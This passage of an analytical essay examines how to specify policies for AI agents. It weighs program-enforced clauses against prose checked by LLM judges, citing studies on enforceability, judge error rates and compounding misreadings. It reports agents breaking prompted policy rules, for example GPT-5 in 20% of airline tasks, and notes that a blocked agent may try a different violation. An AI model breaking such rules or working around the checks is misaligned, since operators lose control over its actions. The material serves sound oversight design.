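People may also lack a stable standard. When Im and the second annotator judged whether the agent had complied with the written policy, they first agreed on only 65.0% of runs. After they settled on a more exact criterion and tried again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.306. They then resolved their differences, and Im estimated that calling every run compliant would match 68.8% of their final labels. None of the four main evaluation methods did better, so the comparison can't show which one judges compliance best.

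Researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct, which hides such disagreements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined tasks in which an item can have more than one correct rating. The usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple correct ratings.

Unanimous labels don't prove that a rule is clear, either, because all the labelers may have missed the same second reading. An operator who knows both readings of the deletion clause can ask the judge for a verdict on the three unapproved deletions under each. A wrong verdict under either reading is the judge's mistake and can't be blamed on the clause's ambiguity. If both verdicts are right, the operator still has to decide which reading they meant.

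## How much of the specification can stay in prose?

No study seems to have measured what share of a specification's clauses can stay in prose, to be checked by a judge instead of a program, before checking becomes unreliable. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, where they count how many of the rules in agents' policies a program could enforce. They decline to define how verifiable a rule has to be, arguing that verifiability is a matter of degree and any threshold would be arbitrary.

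An operator wouldn't learn much from the percentage of clauses left in prose. Suppose two specifications each have nine formal clauses and one in prose. The prose clause covers the tone of emails in the first specification and which invoices to pay in the second. Both are 10% prose, but a misreading would do little harm in the first and could empty a bank account in the second.

### How much people have formalised

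Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three simulated agents. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not fulfil, then checked whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
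| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

About two-thirds of the 93 requirements would need only a simple test on a tool call, such as checking whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five need temporal logic or a record of where information came from. The requirements that no program could enforce are mostly about tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

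The 74% is probably too high for a typical policy. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found only five with general rules specific enough to verify. The airline and car policies are two of those five. Most of the others gave the agent no safety rules, or only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". A language model wrote the medical policy after the researchers asked for verifiable rules. The researchers call 74% a conservative lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more of the requirements. That may be true of these three policies, but it doesn't extend to policies that nobody selected for being verifiable.

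An older and larger survey, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, found that 511 of 555 specifications (92%) fitted its patterns, and that three simple patterns covered about 80%. But most of the 555 were already in a formal language, so the 92% doesn't measure how much prose can be formalised. The researchers also added variants to their patterns as the survey turned them up, and they or their collaborators and students had written 304 of the specifications. The survey does suggest that the rules people choose to formalise usually have a simple logical shape. The difficulty is more often in deciding what each predicate refers to in the world.

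The number of rules a translation covers can also be misleading. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models translate the same 88-rule medical policy into Amazon's Cedar language. The automatic translation covered more rules than the 23 for which Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of the agent doing 300 ordinary tasks. In one set of recordings, the agent tried to change a medical record in 89 runs, and the Cedar policy blocked all 89.

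Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the agent may have skipped a confirmation the policy requires. But a policy that banned every change would also have blocked all 89, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent could still do its work. One rule required confirmation before a change, and another required the agent to restate which patient the change was for. Each rule fired 416 times across the recordings, which suggests neither distinguished good changes from bad ones.

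### Deciding clause by clause

A clause can become a program only if the system can observe its predicates, and if the action can't be undone, the system must observe them before the action happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a related limit on checks that allow or block each action as the agent proposes it. Even with perfect information, such a check can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite moment. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is exact, but no check of this kind can enforce it, because the confirmation comes after the check has allowed the payment, and the check can't reverse the payment if no confirmation follows. The operator has to reword the rule to require something before the payment, or accept a check that finds violations afterwards.

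Even if software can check every condition in a clause, the clause is not ready to be coded if independent readers disagree about what it means. The airline's ban on changing basic economy flights has two readings, and both are easy to program, so an engineer could implement one without noticing the other. The operator should therefore test the clause on a panel of readers first and rewrite it if they disagree, even if it will stay in prose.

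The cost of a wrong verdict matters most when the operator has to choose between an imperfect program and an imperfect judge. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a month outside the company and ten contain confidential information. A program that looks for labelled files catches six of the ten and wrongly blocks 50 emails. A judge catches nine and wrongly blocks 100. If each wrong block costs $5 of somebody's time and each leak costs $L$, the monthly costs are

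$$\text{program: } 4L + 250 \qquad \text{judge: } L + 500$$

The judge is the better choice once a leak costs more than about $83. High stakes therefore don't always favor the formal rule, because a crude rule can miss more than a judge does. The operator could also block any email that either the judge or the rule flags, which would let through at most one leak and wrongly block at most 150 emails.

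Whether the action can be undone determines when the check has to run. If a mistake is easy to reverse, a person or a judge can look at a sample of traces the next day. If it isn't, the check has to run before the action, and someone has to deal with the legitimate actions it delays.

### A ten-clause policy

These criteria can be applied to an invented policy for an office agent that handles files, email and payments. Clauses 2, 3 and 5 are adapted from Ray's example of an email and payments assistant.

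| Clause | Form | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not delete or archive a file until the user has approved that action on that file. | Formal | An approval button that records the file and the action |
| 2. Do not pay any supplier more than $500 in a day. | Formal | A running total for each supplier and a reliable clock |
| 3. Send nothing from a mailbox after its owner withdraws access. | Formal | A record of the withdrawal |
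| 4. Record every payment in the ledger. | Formal, after rewording | A ledger entry made before each payment |
| 5. Do not send confidential information outside the company. | Formal with a substitute | Labelled files, plus a judge for everything else |
| 6. Pay only genuine invoices. | Formal with a substitute | An order with the same supplier and amount |
| 7. Do not write to customers who want to be left alone. | Formal with a substitute | A do-not-contact list |
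| 8. Be courteous. | Prose | A judge that reads a sample of sent emails |
| 9. Include everything important in meeting summaries. | Prose | Corrections from people who were at the meeting |
| 10. Ask before doing anything unusual. | Prose | The agent's judgement |

The even spread across the three forms comes from the choice of clauses and is not evidence about real policies.

The substitute in clause 6, checking whether an invoice matches an order, can give the wrong answer. An invoice can match an order even though the goods never arrived, and a plumber called to fix a burst pipe may send a genuine invoice with no order behind it. Because payments are hard to recover, the operator would probably have the program hold every unmatched invoice for a person to review. The list in clause 7 also has gaps, since a customer who replies "please stop writing to me" isn't on it until someone adds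 them. That mistake usually requires no more than an apology, so the operator can accept it.

The airline's policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues give a substitute for this clause that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's response "exactly matches the word 'compensation'". A customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" would get nothing. Because the substitute only controls the tools, the agent could still offer compensation unprompted in conversation, which the original clause prohibits. The substitute is also ambiguous, since it could require the word to be the customer's whole message or just part of it.

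Clauses 5 and 8 both need a judge, but at different times. An email can't be unsent, so the judge has to check it for confidential information before it goes. A curt email does less damage, so the judge can check tone after the email is sent, and the operator can correct the agent's manner then.

Nobody can write a complete definition of "unusual" for clause 10, but the operator can supplement the clause by listing the tools whose effects are permanent and blocking any use of them unless another clause permits it.

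### How small errors add up

Suppose a specification has 40 clauses and each has an independent 2% chance of being misread. The chance that all 40 are read as intended is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

To raise this to 95%, the operator would have to reduce the chance of misreading each clause to about 0.13%. The assumed 2% isn't pessimistic. Dwyer and colleagues found that about ten of their 555 specifications, or 1.8%, were clearly wrong, and those were only the mistakes an outsider could spot. The students who modelled a toy misread a far larger share of its ambiguous requirements.

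The calculation also assumes that misreading one clause doesn't change the chance of misreading another. Without that assumption, the chance of reading all 40 correctly could be anywhere from 20%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 98%, if they always do.

Clauses that share a term tend to be misread together. Suppose the 40 clauses depend on ten terms, such as "approved" and "customer", with four clauses to each term, and the agent has a 2% chance of misreading each term. It then reads all 40 clauses correctly 82% of the time. The average number of misread clauses is still 0.8, but the errors come in groups of four. An operator therefore gains more from carefully testing the word "approved" once than from testing any one of the clauses that contain it.

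An error in one clause can also make an error in another less likely. Suppose "customer" should include former customers in a clause about keeping records but exclude them in a clause about marketing. A reader who gives the word one meaning throughout will get exactly one of the two clauses wrong. If half of readers choose each meaning, each clause is read correctly half the time, but no reader gets both right. If the errors were independent, 25% of readers would get both right.

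Experiments on instructions about the form of a text have found that failing one instruction can make failing another more or less likely. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to twelve instructions at once, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship. The small correlation came from instructions that shared a feature. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that depends on that number. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

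Those two figures illustrate independence poorly, though, because $0.41^8$ is less than 0.1%, not 5.7%. The reported figure is probably so much higher because it averages over strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the successes. An operator should therefore use the error rate of the model they run.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found more interference. They tested 231 pairs of instructions, 15 of which were logically impossible to satisfy together. For about 12% of the remaining pairs, they report that models followed both instructions less often than the success rates for each instruction alone would predict, although their own confidence interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%. In one response, a model broke four other instructions by following an instruction to output JSON, a rigid data format. Neither experiment tested whether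 models understood the clauses of a policy, so it is unknown how misreadings of real policies depend on one another.

The operator can still calculate a limit that holds whatever the dependence, because the chance that at least one error occurs is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This is called the union bound. For a mixed specification, let $t_i$ be the chance that formal clause $i$ is a wrong translation, including its predicates. Let $n_j$ be the number of times a judge applies prose clause $j$ during a task, and $e_j$ the chance that each verdict is wrong. Then

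$$P(\text{any error}) \;\le\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{formal}} t_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prose}} n_j\,e_j$$

With 30 formal clauses and an error rate of 0.5% each, the first sum is 15%. With ten prose clauses, each applied five times by a judge with a 1% error rate per verdict, the second is 50%. The prose clauses are a quarter of this specification but account for more than three-quarters of the bound. A more accurate judge or fewer verdicts would lower the bound. Testing a formal clause has a more lasting benefit, because it can catch a translation error that would otherwise affect every task until someone corrected it, and a correct translation stays correct until the policy or the tools change.

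The bound treats all errors alike, whatever their cost. If losses add up, the expected loss is exactly the sum of each error's probability times its cost, even when the errors are dependent. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 deserves more attention than a 20% chance of losing $100, so the operator can start with the clauses where probability times cost is largest.

Showing that a judge's error rate is low enough takes a lot of labelled examples. Ray sets the judge's threshold on known violations, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the share of future violations the judge will miss. With $n$ known violations, the method can't guarantee a limit below $1/(n+1)$, even if the judge catches every one. Ray had 35 violations and used about half of them to set the threshold. With so few, any judge would have to block everything to guarantee a 5% limit, as all 23 judges in the experiment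 did. Limiting the risk to 5% over a task with 20 risky steps means 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 labelled violations. Ray notes that labelling whole tasks avoids dividing the 5% among the steps.

The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the labelled ones. Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. After a refusal, one agent might stop while another tries a different violation, even if the two look identical in recordings made without any check. The operator therefore has to test the agent with the check switched on. Mondl and colleagues replayed old recordings, which can't show how an agent responds to being blocked.

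### Rules, judgement or a mixture

Security researchers tend to favour explicit rules that software enforces when the agent tries to act. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program whose operating system doesn't rely on it to behave well. The rules apply whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims, and they still apply when the operator changes models.

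Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence that programs can enforce rules without making agents useless. GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline tasks, even though the rules were in its prompt. When programs enforced those rules, GPT-5 couldn't break them, and it completed 70% of the tasks instead of 68%. Task success didn't fall in any of their experiments, perhaps because a refusal with an explanation lets the agent try something permitted. The weakness, as with the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, is that the guarantee covers only the policy as written.

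Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules for Claude, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to work without a checklist. It also argues that training on a narrow rule could make a model behave worse in unrelated situations. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

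The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more general version of the argument. He called rules "open-textured", meaning that however clear they are in ordinary cases, they become uncertain in cases the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it might not cover a child's electric toy car. Drafters can settle the cases they think of by writing more, but there will always be cases they didn't think of.

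Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets it afterwards, when a court applies it. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A prose instruction such as "No refunds after 30 days" is a rule, because its content is fixed in advance. A court can order compensation after it decides that somebody drove carelessly, but a later verdict on an agent can't restore a deleted file. A standard that governs an irreversible action therefore needs someone to apply it before the agent acts.

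Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that clear rules make most sense when errors would be serious enough to make predictability critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. It also sets hard constraints on things Claude should never do. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that the constitution defines terms, ranks priorities and works through examples. In practice, it is already something of a mixture of firm rules and looser prose.

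A fuller mixture would put clauses in controlled language where possible, attach worked cases to the rest, and send doubtful actions to a person. The worked cases can show the agent what a vague word means and give the operator a test for any program or judge that applies it. Hong and colleagues take a position close to this, recommending programs for the most important requirements and judges for the rest.

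A specification kept partly in prose is weakest where it relies on a person's judgment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error as something a secure design must allow for, because a user may not understand a permission request and an administrator may write a policy that is too loose. A person who approves nearly everything adds little protection, so this approach works only if few actions need their approval.

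High-stakes payments are the easiest case to decide. Suppose a supplier emails new bank details just before an $80,000 payment. A rule that two managers must confirm any new account stops the payment, however convincing the email is. An agent relying on judgement might well be suspicious, but if it wrongly paid in even one of a hundred such cases, the average loss would be $800 per case, while a phone call to check costs almost nothing. A specification that mixes formal rules with prose gives the same result as the rule, because any sensible operator would make this clause formal.

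Suppose a hospital emails the agent on a Saturday to ask for an injured employee's emergency contact. Nobody foresaw this request, and the policy forbids sending personal information about staff outside the company. A program that enforces that rule would refuse. An agent with good judgement might send the details, which would be a serious mistake if the email were fake. It might also think of something better, such as giving the hospital's number to the emergency contact. The strict rule would probably block that message too, because it reveals the employee's injury to someone outside the company.

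Under the mixture, the agent could use its judgement to propose the message, and a manager on call would need only a minute to approve it. But the manager may not answer on a Saturday, so the operator has to decide in advance what the agent should do if there is no reply. Blocking is the safer default for most disclosures, but here it could leave an injured person alone in hospital.
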